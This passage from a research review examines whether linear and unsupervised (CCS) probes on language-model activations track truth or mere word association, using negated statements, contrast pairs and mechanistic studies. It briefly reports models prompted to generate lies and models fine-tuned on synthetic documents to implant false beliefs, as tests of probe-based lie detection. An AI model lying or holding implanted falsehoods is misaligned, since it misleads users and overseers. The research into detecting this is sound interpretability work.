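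A more direct test used Llama-3-8B, which had to complete a statement about the language a person speaks after reading two other statements of the same kind. The correct answer was 4.55 times less probable when both earlier statements were false than when both were true. This fits the hypothesis, but the false statements are also improbable text, and a model that became less confident after reading improbable text could show the same drop.

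A linear classifier separated true from false statements in this dataset with over 95% accuracy in the middle and late layers. To test whether the model uses this information, the researchers took the direction from the mean activation for false statements to the mean for true ones at layer 11, and added three times this difference to that layer's activations. The probability of the correct answer tended to rise, even after false statements. The direction therefore affects the output, but it may still partly represent association because the statements were affirmative.

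### Truth as a property of the source

Joshi, Rando and colleagues (2023) had earlier proposed a related explanation in *Personas as a Way to Model Truthfulness in Language Models*. They suggest that reliable sources, such as the BBC and the *New York Times*, share beliefs and a writing style, so a model can group them into a truthful "persona". The model can then infer from the context which persona is writing and continue the text as that persona would.

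Joshi and colleagues first tested Alpaca, a model trained to follow instructions, on TruthfulQA, a set of questions that invite common misconceptions. A linear probe could predict from the question alone whether Alpaca's answer would be truthful, with an F1 score of about 65% (F1 combines the rates of missed cases and false alarms). The answer did not exist yet, so the probe can't have detected its truth value. They think the probe probably detected the style of the question or a false assumption in it.

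Training Alpaca on truthful answers raised its truthfulness on unrelated questions from 32% to 58%, as judged by people, while training on ordinary trivia did not raise it. However, "no" is often the right answer in TruthfulQA, so a model could score higher by answering "no" more often. On a second set of misconceptions, truthfulness rose only from 54% to 59%, well within the margin of error.

Joshi and colleagues also trained small models on arithmetic in which every operator has a true and a false meaning, and a token at the start of each equation names its writer. Probes for truthfulness generalised better to new operators when some writers were truthful about every operator than when each was truthful about different operators. Linear probes on the activations just before the answer could decode both the true result (92 to 100% accuracy) and the false one (79 to 96%), whichever type of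 writer the equation named. They infer that the model computes both answers and then selects the one that fits the persona.

A probe that reads a persona may therefore be reading style, and Joshi and colleagues acknowledge that the features behind their results could be spurious. The corpora of Ravfogel and colleagues rule this out, because the only cue to a sequence's truth is whether the subject and attribute match. Real models probably have both kinds of information. In *Implicit meta-learning may lead language models to trust more reliable sources*, Krasheninnikov, Krasheninnikov and colleagues (2023) fine-tuned models on text in which random strings marked the useful passages. In later training, the models made more use of text that carried the same mark.

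### A match is not the same as closeness

In the four-token corpora, each subject's correct attribute is also the one that follows it most often. Even if only half the sequences are true, the correct attribute follows its subject about half the time, while each wrong attribute follows it about once in a thousand times. The model learns the facts from these co-occurrences, so its encoding of truth is built from association.

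The code nevertheless represents something other than the strength of an association. Marseille is closely associated with France, so a probe that measured association would score "The capital of France is Marseille" well above "The capital of France is Osaka". The mechanism in the toy model compares the stated attribute with the recalled one, and would treat both statements as mismatches. The experiments don't test this case, because random corruption makes all wrong attributes about equally rare, whereas real falsehoods often involve closely associated words.

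A match also does not always mean that a statement is true. The corpora contain no negation. In "Paris is not in France" the two names match, so the mechanism alone would mark the statement as true, and a model would need a further step to reverse the result. Ravfogel and colleagues trained each CounterFact model on a single relation, so it remains unclear whether facts about languages and facts about birthplaces would share one direction. They present their mechanism as one possible route to a truth direction and expect there are others.

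### When a falsehood is as common as the truth

*Truth as a Compression Artifact in Language Model Training* (Krestnikov, 2026) separated truth from frequency by training models on mathematical problems that each appear twice, once with a correct solution and once with a wrong one. The usual test compares the probability of the correct answer with that of one wrong answer, which is misleading when many wrong answers are possible. A model that only reproduces frequencies might assign a probability of 50% to the correct answer and 5% to each of ten wrong answers. The correct answer would be more probable than each wrong answer, although the model has no preference for truth. Krestnikov therefore calculated the correct answer's share of the probability given to all possible answers, which is 50% for a model that only reproduces frequencies.

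When the errors were random, a model with 86 million parameters favoured the correct answer in 59.0% of pairs, a modest preference that smaller models trained on the same text did not show. When the errors all followed one consistent false rule, the figure was 48.8%, or 49.3% among answers of equal length, and it stayed near 50% in models of up to 3 billion parameters. With consistent errors, the model favoured whichever rule was more frequent in the text. It chose the false rule in 72% of pairs when there were three false solutions for every two correct ones, and in 90% when there were four for every one. The one exception was a false rule that altered only the first multiplication in each problem, where the correct answer kept a small advantage.

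Krestnikov found a similar result with Wikipedia text after changing every "France" to "Japan", every "Paris" to "Tokyo", and other names in half of the training paragraphs. The models showed no preference for the original versions. These experiments measured only outputs, but they suggest that a model will recall a consistent falsehood if it is more common than the truth. An internal code that compares statements with recalled facts would then register the true statement as a mismatch.

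Slocum, Minder and colleagues came close to testing this with truth probes in *Believe It or Not* (2025). They fine-tuned Llama 3.3 70B on 40,000 generated documents supporting one false claim, for example that cakes bake best at 450 °F rather than 350 °F, mixed with an equal number of ordinary web pages. They then applied probes trained on unrelated general knowledge. For most claims, the probes tended to classify the false version as true and the original fact as false. The main exceptions were blatant falsehoods, such as an inverse cube law of gravity.

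A truth probe should follow what the model represents as true, so these reversals don't show that the probes failed. The fine-tuned models used many of the false claims in indirectly related tasks and defended them in debate, which goes beyond repeating an association. But a system prompt stating the claim also reversed the probes, and models prompted in this way often abandoned the claim under pressure. A probe can therefore register a claim made in the context, even if the model does not maintain it.

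Slocum and colleagues also searched for any direction that could still identify the false claims. They implanted 20 false and 20 true claims in Llama 3.1 8B, added 20 topics they had not implanted, and tested probes on claims about topics left out of the probes' training. The probes identified most of the implanted falsehoods but missed the most plausible ones, which concerned recent events. An analysis of one probe found that it responded partly to how normal a text seemed, and the generated documents contained more words expressing surprise than ordinary web text, so the probes' success doesn't show that the model still represented the truth.

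## Evidence from negated and opposite statements

The matching mechanism that Ravfogel and colleagues found would, by itself, mark "Paris is not in France" as true. Negated statements are easy to write and label, so researchers can check whether probes fit to full-size language models make the same mistake.

Such a check uses a contrast set, a kind of test that Matt Gardner and colleagues proposed in 2020 for language-processing systems. The experimenter edits an existing test item just enough to flip its correct label. A system that relies on an incidental feature of the original will often give the edited item the same label as before, which is now wrong.

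Inserting "not" is the most informative edit for testing a truth probe, because it flips a statement's truth value but keeps the association between its names. Changing "Paris is in France" to "Paris is in Japan" alters both. Joining statements with "and" or "or" doesn't separate truth from association either. "Paris is in France and Rome is in Italy" is true exactly when both pairs of names belong together, so a probe that detects only association could classify such statements correctly by adding up the two associations and applying a high cut-off. For "or", a lower cut-off would work.

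### How a mixed probe behaves

As before, let t be +1 for a true statement and −1 for a false one, and let a be +1 for strong association and −1 for weak. Then a = t in affirmative statements about cities and a = −t in negated ones.

Suppose a probe's score is t + 2a. The score equals 3t on affirmative statements, so true statements score 3 and false ones −3. It equals −t on negated statements, so true statements score −1 and false ones 1. The AUROC is 1 for affirmative statements and 0 for negated ones, even though truth contributes to every score.

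More generally, a score of αt + βa becomes (α + β)t on affirmative statements and (α − β)t on negated ones. With positive weights, the probe inverts the ranking of negated statements whenever β is larger than α. Inversion therefore shows that association, or something that behaves like it, outweighs truth in the probe, though truth may still contribute to the score.

A researcher can calculate the size of each component from the average scores, even for a probe fitted only to affirmative statements. In the example, true affirmative statements score 6 points above false ones, and true negated statements score 2 points below false ones. Truth contributes half the sum of these gaps, (6 − 2)/2 = 2, and association contributes half their difference, (6 + 2)/2 = 4.

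Negated statements are informative only when combined with affirmative ones. A probe fitted and tested only on negated statements could score perfectly by putting a negative weight on association.

### Why a "not" flag is not enough

A model could record association (a) and, separately, whether the sentence contains "not" (p). If p is +1 for an affirmative statement and −1 for a negated one, the truth value t equals a × p in all four kinds of statement. But a linear probe can only add a and p, giving a score of αa + βp + c, where α and β are weights and c is a constant.

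| Statement | a | p | True? | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Paris is in France | +1 | +1 | yes | α + β + c |
| Paris is in Japan | −1 | +1 | no | −α + β + c |
| Paris is not in France | +1 | −1 | no | α − β + c |
| Paris is not in Japan | −1 | −1 | yes | −α − β + c |

The scores of the two true statements add up to 2c, and so do those of the two false ones. If a cut-off k separated them, the true scores would add up to more than 2k and the false scores to less than 2k, which is impossible when the sums are equal. So no linear probe can recover truth from association and a "not" flag alone. This is the exclusive-or problem, a standard example of a task that no linear classifier can solve. A statement here is false if either its names are strongly associated or it is affirmative, but not both.

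Accuracy can hide this failure. With α = β = 1 and c = 0, the scores are 2, 0, 0 and −2, and a cut-off of 1 labels three of the four statements correctly. An accuracy of 75% on a balanced mixture therefore doesn't require the model to have combined association with negation. The AUROC is a better guide, because it is 0.5 for any choice of weights. (The scores lie symmetrically around c, so for every pair that the probe ranks correctly, it ranks another one wrongly.)

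A linear probe that sorts such a mixture almost perfectly must be using something in the activation other than a and p, which the model computed in an earlier, nonlinear step. A nonlinear probe, such as Azaria and Mitchell's neural network, could combine a and p itself, so its success would be weaker evidence about what the model computed.

Even a linear probe's success has two explanations. The model may represent truth, or it may represent association and reverse it when the sentence contains "not". The four statements in the table can't distinguish between the two, because a × p and t are equal in every row.

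### The first test on negated statements

Levinstein and Herrmann (2023), in *Still No Lie Detector for Language Models*, tested Azaria and Mitchell's method on negations. They rebuilt the classifier for the 60-layer LLaMA-30B, using activations from the last word of each statement. For each topic and layer, they trained ten classifiers and kept the most accurate. They then negated some of the statements about scientific facts and companies. For example, "The earth orbits the sun" became "The earth doesn't orbit the sun".

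| Test statements | Negations in training? | Last layer | Layer 56 | Layer 52 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Facts | no | 0.83 | 0.82 | 0.81 |
| Negated facts | no | 0.41 | 0.37 | 0.37 |
| Negated facts | yes, about companies | 0.53 | 0.57 | 0.60 |
| Companies | no | 0.72 | 0.77 | 0.74 |
| Negated companies | no | 0.56 | 0.46 | 0.43 |
| Negated companies | yes, about facts | 0.57 | 0.63 | 0.60 |

The figures are accuracies, and about half of the negated statements were true, so guessing would give roughly 0.5. When the training data included no negations, five of the six results on negated statements were worse than guessing. Levinstein and Herrmann concluded that the classifiers had probably learned some other feature that correlates with truth in the training data.

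But the inversion was only partial. A classifier that ignored "not" and scored 0.82 on the original facts should score about 0.18 on their negations, since every correct answer would become wrong and every wrong answer correct. The actual accuracies, 0.37 to 0.41, lie between that figure and chance. The classifiers may have detected a mixture of truth and association, or the word "not" may have shifted all the scores in one direction, which would pull accuracy towards 0.5 whatever the classifiers had learned. Accuracy at a single cut-off isn't enough to distinguish these explanations.

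Adding negated statements about the other topic to the training data helped the classifiers less than expected. But these classifiers had also trained on the affirmative version of every test statement. A classifier that had memorised "The earth orbits the sun" as true would tend to label "The earth doesn't orbit the sun" as true too. The poor results after the extra training may therefore partly reflect memorisation by a flexible classifier, rather than a lack of a truth representation in LLaMA-30B.

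### Opposite, perpendicular and aligned directions

Marks and Tegmark included negated statements from the start. They wrote most of their datasets from fixed templates, using facts that the models were very likely to know. The last column of the table shows how association relates to truth in each dataset.

| Dataset | Form of the statements | Association and truth |
|---|---|---|
| cities | The city of [city] is in [country] | agree |
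| neg_cities | The city of [city] is not in [country] | disagree |
| sp_en_trans | The Spanish word "[word]" means "[English word]" | agree |
| neg_sp_en_trans | The Spanish word "[word]" does not mean "[English word]" | disagree |
| larger_than | [number] is larger than [number] | unrelated |
| smaller_than | [number] is smaller than [number] | unrelated |
| cities_cities_conj | It is the case both that [statement] and that [statement] | agree |
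| cities_cities_disj | It is the case either that [statement] or that [statement] | agree |

They added three less tidy collections from earlier work: 1,200 claims about companies, 4,450 claims of various kinds, and 31,960 statements from CounterFact. They also included text that makes no factual claims, to test whether probes detect likelihood instead of truth.

The probabilities that LLaMA-2-70B assigned to the statements confirm that negation reverses the usual relationship between truth and probability. The correlation between truth and log probability was 0.85 for affirmative statements about cities and −0.63 for negated ones. For the Spanish words, the correlations were 0.95 and −0.89. After "The city of Paris is not in", the model still assigned "France" the highest probability of any country.

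Marks and Tegmark then plotted the activations using principal component analysis, which finds the directions along which a set of points varies most. In the early layers of LLaMA-2-13B, the direction from false to true in the dataset of affirmative statements about cities was opposite to the direction in the dataset of negated ones. The two directions were roughly perpendicular at layer 12 and aligned in later layers. They interpreted this to mean that the early layers represent a feature like "close association", which has opposite relationships with truth in the two datasets, and that a more abstract concept becomes more prominent in later layers.

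The decomposition of activations into truth and association accounts for all three stages. If h = t·u + a·v + r, where r averages out, the axis from false to true is proportional to u + v for affirmative statements and to u − v for negated ones. The dot product of these axes is

(u + v) · (u − v) = |u|² − |v|²

The axes point in opposite directions if u is zero, are perpendicular if u and v have the same length, and coincide if v is zero. A model can therefore produce this sequence with the same representation of truth at every stage, if the truth component grows relative to the association component from layer to layer.

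Principal component analysis shows only the largest sources of variation, so this plot can miss a weak component. Opposite axes in an early layer mean that association dominates there, but truth could also be represented too weakly to appear.

Representations of number comparisons change similarly with model size. LLaMA-2-7B grouped the statements by surface features. In LLaMA-2-13B, true and false statements separated along opposite directions for "larger than" and "smaller than", and in LLaMA-2-70B they separated along the same direction for both.

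Association in the sense of co-occurrence explains these results poorly. The datasets contain every ordered pair of 45 numbers, so "sixty-one is larger than seventy-four" appears alongside "seventy-four is larger than sixty-one". An association between two numbers that ignores their order can't distinguish the true sentence from the false one. A simpler explanation for the opposite directions in the 13B model is that the model represents whether the first number is larger than the second. The first number is larger in true "larger than" statements and in false "smaller than" statements.

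The example helps in interpreting the statements about cities. Opposite directions show that a representation does not yet reflect a particular word, such as "not" or "smaller". That representation may be an association between names or the result of a comparison, such as whether the stated country matches the one the model retrieves for the city.

Negation also does not separate truth from some other properties, such as being commonly believed. "Paris is not in Japan" is true, and practically everyone who knows of Paris would agree with it. Marks and Tegmark accept that their simple, uncontroversial statements cannot separate the two.

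### General and polarity-sensitive directions

Bürger, Hamprecht and Nadler (2024), in *Truth is Universal*, explain the failures on negated statements with two directions. One separates true from false whatever the polarity of the statement. The other also separates them, but with opposite signs for affirmative and negated statements. If g is the general direction, q the polarity-sensitive one and m an average activation, the model is

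h ≈ m + t·g + (t × p)·q

The axis from false to true is then proportional to g + q for affirmative statements and g − q for negated ones. A probe trained only on affirmative statements picks up both g and q, and fails on negated statements if q is strong enough. Training on both kinds of statement solves the problem, because averaging the two axes cancels q and leaves g.

Bürger and colleagues found this two-dimensional pattern in LLaMA-3-8B, with and without instruction training, and in chat versions of LLaMA-2-13B and Gemma-7B. They used it to build a classifier called Training of Truth and Polarity Direction. Trained on simple affirmative and negated statements, the classifier distinguished true statements from false ones with 94% accuracy. They also tested it on 52 scenarios in which LLaMA-3-8B-Instruct generated lies after being given some context. Its accuracy was 95%, plus or minus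 2 percentage points, compared with 79% for logistic regression. Lorenzo Pacchiardi and colleagues did not design these scenarios to set truth against association, so this result is mainly evidence about transfer to more complex text.

On the statements about cities, the polarity-sensitive direction is indistinguishable from association. The quantity t × p is +1 for "Paris is in France" and "Paris is not in France", and −1 for both statements about Japan, so it equals a in all four cases. The equation with g and q is therefore the earlier equation with u and v, with the directions renamed, and the data don't determine whether q is a second truth direction or an association direction.

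Testing wrong answers that are more or less closely associated with the subject could settle whether a probe detects truth or association. For example, Switzerland and Peru are both wrong answers for the country Lyon is in, but Lyon is near the Swiss border, so texts presumably mention it with Switzerland more often than with Peru.

| Statement | t × p | Association |
|---|---|---|
| Lyon is in France | +1 | strong |
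| Lyon is in Switzerland | −1 | moderate |
| Lyon is in Peru | −1 | weak |

If q represents association, the activation for "Lyon is in Switzerland" should lie between those for the true statement and the other false one along that direction. If q represents whether the statement without "not" would be true, the two false statements should lie close together. The same comparison works for the negated versions, whose activations should again follow the order of association if q represents it. The cities data were not built for this test, because Marks and Tegmark chose the wrong countries by how often they occurred among the right ones, not by how closely they were linked to the city.

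It is also unclear whether the general direction, g, is a single feature. In an online discussion of *Truth is Universal*, a reader asked whether g might be a combination of several narrower features that happens to work on the tested statements but could fail elsewhere, for example on French text. Bürger replied that the experiments could not rule this out. As evidence for g, he noted that it performed reasonably well on new topics, new types of statement, the lying scenarios and sentences that ended in a different punctuation mark.

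### The change from layer to layer

Bürger and colleagues analysed one layer of each model. Poulis and colleagues examined every layer of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and found that the two-dimensional pattern is part of a transition across layers. At each layer, they trained a linear probe on affirmative statements about cities and tested it on negated ones.

From layer 4 onwards, the probe was almost perfect on new affirmative statements. On negated statements, its AUROC was close to 0 in layers 4 to 10 and recovered in the middle layers. A researcher who chose a layer by accuracy on affirmative statements alone would therefore miss the problem, and could end up with a probe that ranks true and false negated statements in nearly the reverse order.

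Poulis and colleagues also measured how much of the truth-related variation in the activations each direction explains. At layer 7, the polarity-sensitive direction explained about 0.38 of it and the general direction 0.1. At layer 12, which Bürger and colleagues had analysed, each explained about 0.33. By layer 16, the general direction explained more than the polarity-sensitive one, whose share was falling.

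These shares fit the algebra well. If the two directions are perpendicular and the shares are proportional to the directions' squared lengths, the cosine between the axes for affirmative and negated statements is the difference between the shares divided by their sum. This rough calculation gives (0.1 − 0.38)/(0.1 + 0.38) = −0.58 at layer 7 and zero at layer 12. A probe fitted to affirmative statements should therefore classify negated ones the wrong way round at layer 7, do no better than chance near layer 12, and succeed after that, which is broadly what happened. Marks and Tegmark saw the same sequence in their plots of a different model.

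Poulis and colleagues describe the early probes as capturing sentence polarity. Taken literally, this can't explain the inversion, because all the statements in the negated set have the same polarity. A probe that detected only the presence of "not" would have an AUROC of 0.5 there. An AUROC near 0 requires a signal that differs between France and Japan and persists when "not" is inserted. Association and a comparison with the recalled country both have this property.

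The fitted directions also varied considerably across early layers but much less across late ones. By layer 25, the model had combined "not" with the rest of the sentence, and the truth direction for negated statements accounted for 13.6% of the variation in their activations, more than any single direction perpendicular to it.

### Differences between models

Bao, Zhang and colleagues (2025) argue in *Probing the Geometry of Truth* that simple probes find a truth direction if the model has a consistent one, so failures on negation don't reveal a weakness in probing methods. They also argue that more capable models are more likely to have a consistent truth direction. To test these claims, they trained four kinds of probe on affirmative statements about a topic and tested them on negated statements about the same topic. The six topics included cities, animals, inventors and chemical symbols.

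| Model | Topics with AUROC above 0.5 on negated statements |
|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B, base and chat | 0 of 6 |
| Llama-2-13B, base and chat | 4 of 6 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, base and instruct | 4 of 6 |
| Llama-3.1-70B, base | 5 of 6 |
| Llama-3.1-70B, instruct | 6 of 6 |

From Llama-2-13B-Chat onwards, the four kinds of probe gave nearly the same results, although one was a neural network and the others were linear, which supports the claim that the model matters more than the probe. Bao and colleagues also tested the probes on Llama-3.1-8B with random weights. The AUROC on statements about animals was between 0.50 and 0.58, compared with 1.0 for the trained model, so the probes did not create the separation between true and false statements by themselves. The trained model could still have learned that separation from associations in its training text.

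The criterion for success was lenient, because an AUROC just above 0.5 means only that the truth component slightly outweighs any components whose correlation with truth reverses under negation. In the earlier example, a score of 1.1t + a would succeed on negated statements even though it weights truth and association almost equally.

The choice of layer also complicates comparisons between models. Bao and colleagues used one layer per model, the one where true and false statements were most distinct relative to the variation within each group. For the two versions of Llama-3.1-8B, these were layers 12 and 13, close to where Poulis and colleagues found the two directions equally strong. Near that point, a shift of a few layers can turn failure into success, so some of the variation between models may reflect how far each had processed the sentence by the chosen layer.

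Results from smaller models support this explanation. Poulis and colleagues repeated their tests on three more models, the smallest of which, Gemma-2-2b, has about 2 billion parameters. Transfer between affirmative and negated statements about cities was strong in the later layers of all three, so a model doesn't need 70 billion parameters to represent the truth of such simple negated statements. But Gemma-2-2b is newer than Llama-2-7B and may be better at language despite its size. Testing every layer of Llama-2-7B would show whether it develops a consistent direction in later layers or not at all.

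Reading from a deeper layer does not always prevent inversion. Levinstein and Herrmann found it when they used three late layers of LLaMA-30B. Those layers are close to the output, where the model prepares its prediction of the next token, and information about the whole sentence may be less accessible there.

Bao and colleagues also trained probes on simple affirmative and negated statements, then tested them on pairs of statements joined with "and" or "or". With Llama-3.1-8B, all the probes scored above chance, and for several topics they scored higher on "and" pairs than on "or" pairs. This shows that the probes work on a wider range of sentences, but the joined statements were affirmative, so a probe that adds up associations could also have produced the result.

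### How models process "not"

If a model's early layers ignore "not" and its later layers take it into account, some components in between must process the negation. Two studies from 2026 trace these components while a model completes a sentence or answers a question. Both find that negation competes with a tendency to produce the associated answer.

In *How Language Models Process Negation*, Zhou, Zhou and colleagues (2026) compared prompts such as "An animal that is an amphibian is a" with their negated versions. They turned 162 questions into 648 pairs and checked which of two candidate answers the model chose. Six open models were correct on 92 to 97% of the affirmative prompts but only 45 to 58% of the negated ones. The models produced completions such as "An animal that cannot fly is a bird".

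Inserting "not" still shifted the relative probability of the two answers in the right direction in 95 to 98% of the pairs, though often not far enough to change which was more probable. Zhou and colleagues traced much of the problem to attention heads, the components that copy information from earlier tokens to later ones. In the second half of the model, some of these heads promoted words associated with the negated term, such as "frog" after "not an amphibian".

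To test their effect, the researchers blocked attention heads from a chosen layer onwards, so that information from the rest of the prompt could no longer reach the last token. With the best choice of layer, accuracy on negated prompts rose from 50.5% to 67.8% in Llama-3.1-8B and from 45.2% to 65.9% in Mistral-7B. The middle layers therefore held better information about negation than the output showed.

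They then looked at how the middle layers compute this information. Attention heads first carry "not" to the position of the negated word. Later heads pass on a representation of the whole phrase, which promotes suitable alternatives, such as words related to solids and liquids for "not gas". The same components also suppress the negated concept, but less strongly. Neither "not" nor "gas" promotes "solid" by itself, so a representation of "not gas" is the kind of combined result that the exclusive-or argument requires.

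Yoon, Lim and colleagues (2026), in *How Do LLMs Change Predictions Under Negation?*, asked models questions such as "What is not the capital of Spain?", for which any city except Madrid would be an acceptable answer. When a model had answered the original question correctly, it gave the same answer to the negated version in 37 to 71% of cases, depending on the model. Commercial systems also made this error, GPT-5.6 Luna in 52% of cases and Claude Sonnet 5 in 40%.

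In Gemma 3-12B, adding a negation changed the activation at the last token of the prompt in nearly the same direction for all questions. The average cosine between individual changes and their mean was 0.85 at layer 22. When Yoon and colleagues subtracted this mean change from the activation, the model returned to its original answer in up to 48.6% of cases. The direction therefore works much like the flag p, marking that a question contains a negation in largely the same way whatever the topic.

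In response to this signal, some later attention heads retrieve less information about the original answer, while others retrieve more about the category, such as capital cities. Individual neurons then promote a candidate, such as "Paris". Yoon and colleagues conclude that the model suppresses the original answer instead of using it to determine what to exclude. They give suppression a larger role than Zhou and colleagues do, perhaps because "not the capital of Spain" doesn't point to a particular alternative the way "not gas" does.

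These experiments test which answer a model chooses, whereas a truth probe uses activations from a complete statement. A model that answers "Madrid" to the negated question might still represent "Madrid is not the capital of Spain" as false. But the results show that association can remain active after the model has processed a negation, and may regain influence in later layers. This could help explain why Levinstein and Herrmann's probes failed in layers near the end of LLaMA-30B.

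Yoon and colleagues also found that models repeated the original answer more often when they had been more confident in it. If the same competition affects complete statements, a probe influenced by association should make its worst errors on negations of the facts the model is most confident about, whereas a probe whose errors come only from facts the model hasn't learned should do best on those negations. Sorting a probe's errors on negated statements by the model's confidence in each fact would help distinguish the two kinds of probe.

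## Evidence from contrast pairs without truth labels

Training a probe on labelled statements requires knowing which statements are true. This limits the training data to questions people can already answer, and the probe may learn what people believe instead of what the model represents as true. In *Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision*, Burns, Ye and colleagues (2022) tried to avoid labels with a method called contrast-consistent search (CCS). It uses pairs made up of a statement and its negation. Exactly one of them is true, so a truth probe should give them probabilities that add up to 1. Burns and colleagues expected few other features in a language model to behave this way.

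Collin Burns and his coauthors hoped that a probe trained without truth labels would work even where human judgement fails. In a companion post, *How “Discovering Latent Knowledge …” Fits Into a Broader Alignment Scheme* (2022), Burns argued that methods without labels scale better than methods with them, and might recover beliefs that go beyond human knowledge.

### How the method works

The method completes each yes-or-no question with both answers, giving a contrast pair such as "Are cats mammals? Yes" (x⁺) and "Are cats mammals? No" (x⁻). The researcher runs both texts through the model and records an activation for each.

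The two texts differ in their last word as well as in their truth value. To remove the effect of the last word, Burns and colleagues subtract the average activation of all "Yes" texts from the activation of each "Yes" text, and do the same for the "No" texts. This keeps the difference between true and false texts, because "Yes" is right for some questions and wrong for others.

A linear probe then turns each normalised activation into a probability p. Training adjusts the probe to minimise the sum of two losses, averaged over all pairs:

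consistency loss = [p(x⁺) − (1 − p(x⁻))]²

confidence loss = min(p(x⁺), p(x⁻))²

Suppose the probe gives the "Yes" text about cats a probability of 0.8 and the "No" text 0.3. The consistency loss is (0.8 − 0.7)² = 0.01 and the confidence loss is 0.3² = 0.09, for a total of 0.10. A probe that always returned 0.5 would have no consistency loss but a confidence loss of 0.25. Probabilities of 0.95 and 0.05 would reduce the total to 0.0025. The method answers the question by averaging p(x⁺) and 1 − p(x⁻). In this example the average is (0.8 + 0.7)/2 = 0.75, which means "Yes".

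Swapping 0.95 and 0.05 would leave the loss unchanged, so training doesn't determine which end of the scale means "true". Burns and colleagues scored each probe both ways and reported the higher accuracy, which therefore can't fall below 50%. The probabilities also don't measure the model's confidence because, as Levinstein and Herrmann point out, the confidence loss pushes the probe towards 0 and 1 however uncertain the model is.

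### The original results

Burns and colleagues tested six models on ten datasets, including film reviews, topic classification and common-sense reasoning. The averages below leave out one model that had been trained on nine of the ten datasets.

| Method | Uses labels? | Average accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Asking the model, with its answers balanced between the two options | no | 67.2% |
| CCS | no | 71.2% |
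| Main direction of difference within pairs | no | 70.1% |
| Logistic regression | yes | 83.7% |

The method in the third row applies principal component analysis to the difference between the two activations in each pair. It does not use consistency but comes within about one percentage point of CCS, so most of the performance seems to come from the contrast pairs.

In one experiment, Burns and colleagues began the prompt with wrongly answered questions. UnifiedQA's accuracy fell from 80.4% to 70.9%, while the accuracy of CCS rose from 82.1% to 83.8%. This seemed to separate what a model represents from what it outputs, but they noticed that correctly answered questions affected the models in much the same way. The unusual prompt may therefore have confused UnifiedQA rather than led it to imitate false answers. They did not test CCS on models that were lying.

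### Other features satisfy the loss equally well

Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2023), in *Challenges with unsupervised LLM knowledge discovery*, proved that a probe can minimize the loss without tracking truth. For any yes-or-no property of a question, such as whether it mentions an animal, a probe can give the "Yes" text a probability of 1 and the "No" text 0 when the question has the property, and the reverse when it doesn't. The two probabilities always add up to 1 and one of them is 0, so both terms of the loss are zero, the lowest possible value. But a probe that uses the animal property answers "Yes" to every question that mentions an animal, whatever the right answer is.

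Their second proof takes any trained probe and replaces its output p with 1 − p for both texts in any chosen set of pairs. This flips the probe's answers to those questions but leaves the loss unchanged, provided that the confidence loss is symmetric between values near 0 and near 1. The original confidence loss favours low values, which Farquhar and colleagues corrected. So for any set of answers, some probe gives those answers with the same loss as the original probe.

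These proofs show that such probes exist but, as Farquhar and colleagues acknowledge, not that a linear probe can express them or that training will find them. The researchers therefore ran experiments on three models, training 50 CCS probes from different random starting points in each setting.

One experiment used prompts that asked whether film reviews were positive or negative, with "Banana" added to the end of half the prompts and "Shed" to the rest, at random. Both texts in a pair received the same word. In Chinchilla, a 70-billion-parameter model, accuracy on the reviews fell to 50%. Many of the CCS probes instead separated "Banana" from "Shed" with 100% accuracy. Principal component analysis and clustering, which ignore consistency, also detected the random word.

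They then replaced the random word with a sentence such as "Alice thinks it is positive". The probes predicted Alice's opinion rather than the sentiment of the review. Farquhar and colleagues note that the probes may simply have detected whether the word attributed to Alice matched the word at the end of the text, so this result doesn't mean that the model represents Alice's beliefs.

A subtler version never stated Alice's opinion about the text in question. In the worked examples, she classified texts by topic correctly, except for texts about companies, where she gave wrong answers because she disliked capitalism. Although the CCS probes differed only in their random starting points, almost half of them gave Alice's wrong answer for new texts about companies. The other unsupervised methods mostly gave the right answer.

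The effects were weaker in a version of T5 trained to follow instructions. The random words affected it less, and Farquhar and colleagues used five statements of Alice's opinion to produce a clear effect.

### Pairs of statements and their negations

Levinstein and Herrmann tested CCS on pairs that match its logical motivation more closely. They paired statements about scientific facts and companies with their negations. Only about half of the affirmative statements were true. They trained probes on LLaMA-30B, and the table gives their results for neural-network probes.

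| Layer | Loss | Accuracy | Average p, affirmative | Average p, negated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60 (last) | 0.009 | 55.2% | 0.968 | 0.035 |
| 56 | 0.003 | 56.8% | 0.990 | 0.012 |
| 52 | 0.013 | 50.2% | 0.389 | 0.601 |

The probes met the training objective almost perfectly but were barely more accurate than chance. In layers 56 and 60, they had learned to detect negation, which normalisation was supposed to prevent. Subtracting the averages prevents a linear probe from scoring one group higher on average, but a neural network can use other differences, such as how the activations spread around the average. Linear probes also had low losses and poor accuracy, so they must have found some other feature.

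The choice of layer may have contributed, since supervised probes failed on negation in these same late layers. Bao and colleagues attributed such failures more to the model than to the probe. CCS can do very well in other settings. In *LLM Probing with Contrastive Eigenproblems*, Schouten and Bloem (2025) obtained 99% accuracy on statements about cities with linear CCS probes on layer 16 of Llama-2-7B.

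### Exclusive-ors and the normalisation step

The result with "Banana" and "Shed" is puzzling at first because both texts in a pair end with the same word, so a probe that detected "Banana" would give them the same probability. If that probability were 0.95, the consistency loss would be (0.95 − 0.05)² = 0.81, which is very high.

Rohin Shah, one of Farquhar's co-authors, suggested that the model represents a combination of the random word and the answer. Let y be +1 if the text calls the review positive and −1 if negative, and let d be +1 if the random word is "Banana" and −1 if it is "Shed".

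| Answer and random word | y | d | y × d |
|---|---|---|---|
| positive, Banana | +1 | +1 | +1 |
| negative, Banana | −1 | +1 | −1 |
| positive, Shed | +1 | −1 | −1 |
| negative, Shed | −1 | −1 | +1 |

The product y × d is an exclusive-or, like the combination of association and "not" in the previous section. It changes sign within every pair, as the loss requires. Normalisation removes y but not y × d, because y × d averages zero among the positive texts and among the negative ones. A probe that detects y × d therefore has a low loss, and its answer depends only on the random word. Truth is also an exclusive-or, since a text is correct when its answer matches the review's actual sentiment.

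Samuel Marks, co-author of *The Geometry of Truth*, doubted that a model would represent such a useless combination and tried to disprove it. In the online post *What's up with LLMs representing XORs of arbitrary features*, he described putting "Alice:" before half of his statements about cities and "Bob:" before the rest, and including the negated version of each statement. In LLaMA-2-13B, a linear probe could tell almost perfectly whether exactly one of "Alice" and "not" was present. It still could after he normalised the data as CCS does, by subtracting separate averages for affirmative and negated statements.

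When Marks shuffled the model's weights, the probe's accuracy was no higher than 75%, the most possible without an exclusive-or, so the exclusive-or depends on what the model learned in training. Some models may lack it, however. A reader who tried a similar test on another model reached over 90% on each feature separately but at most 75% on their exclusive-or.

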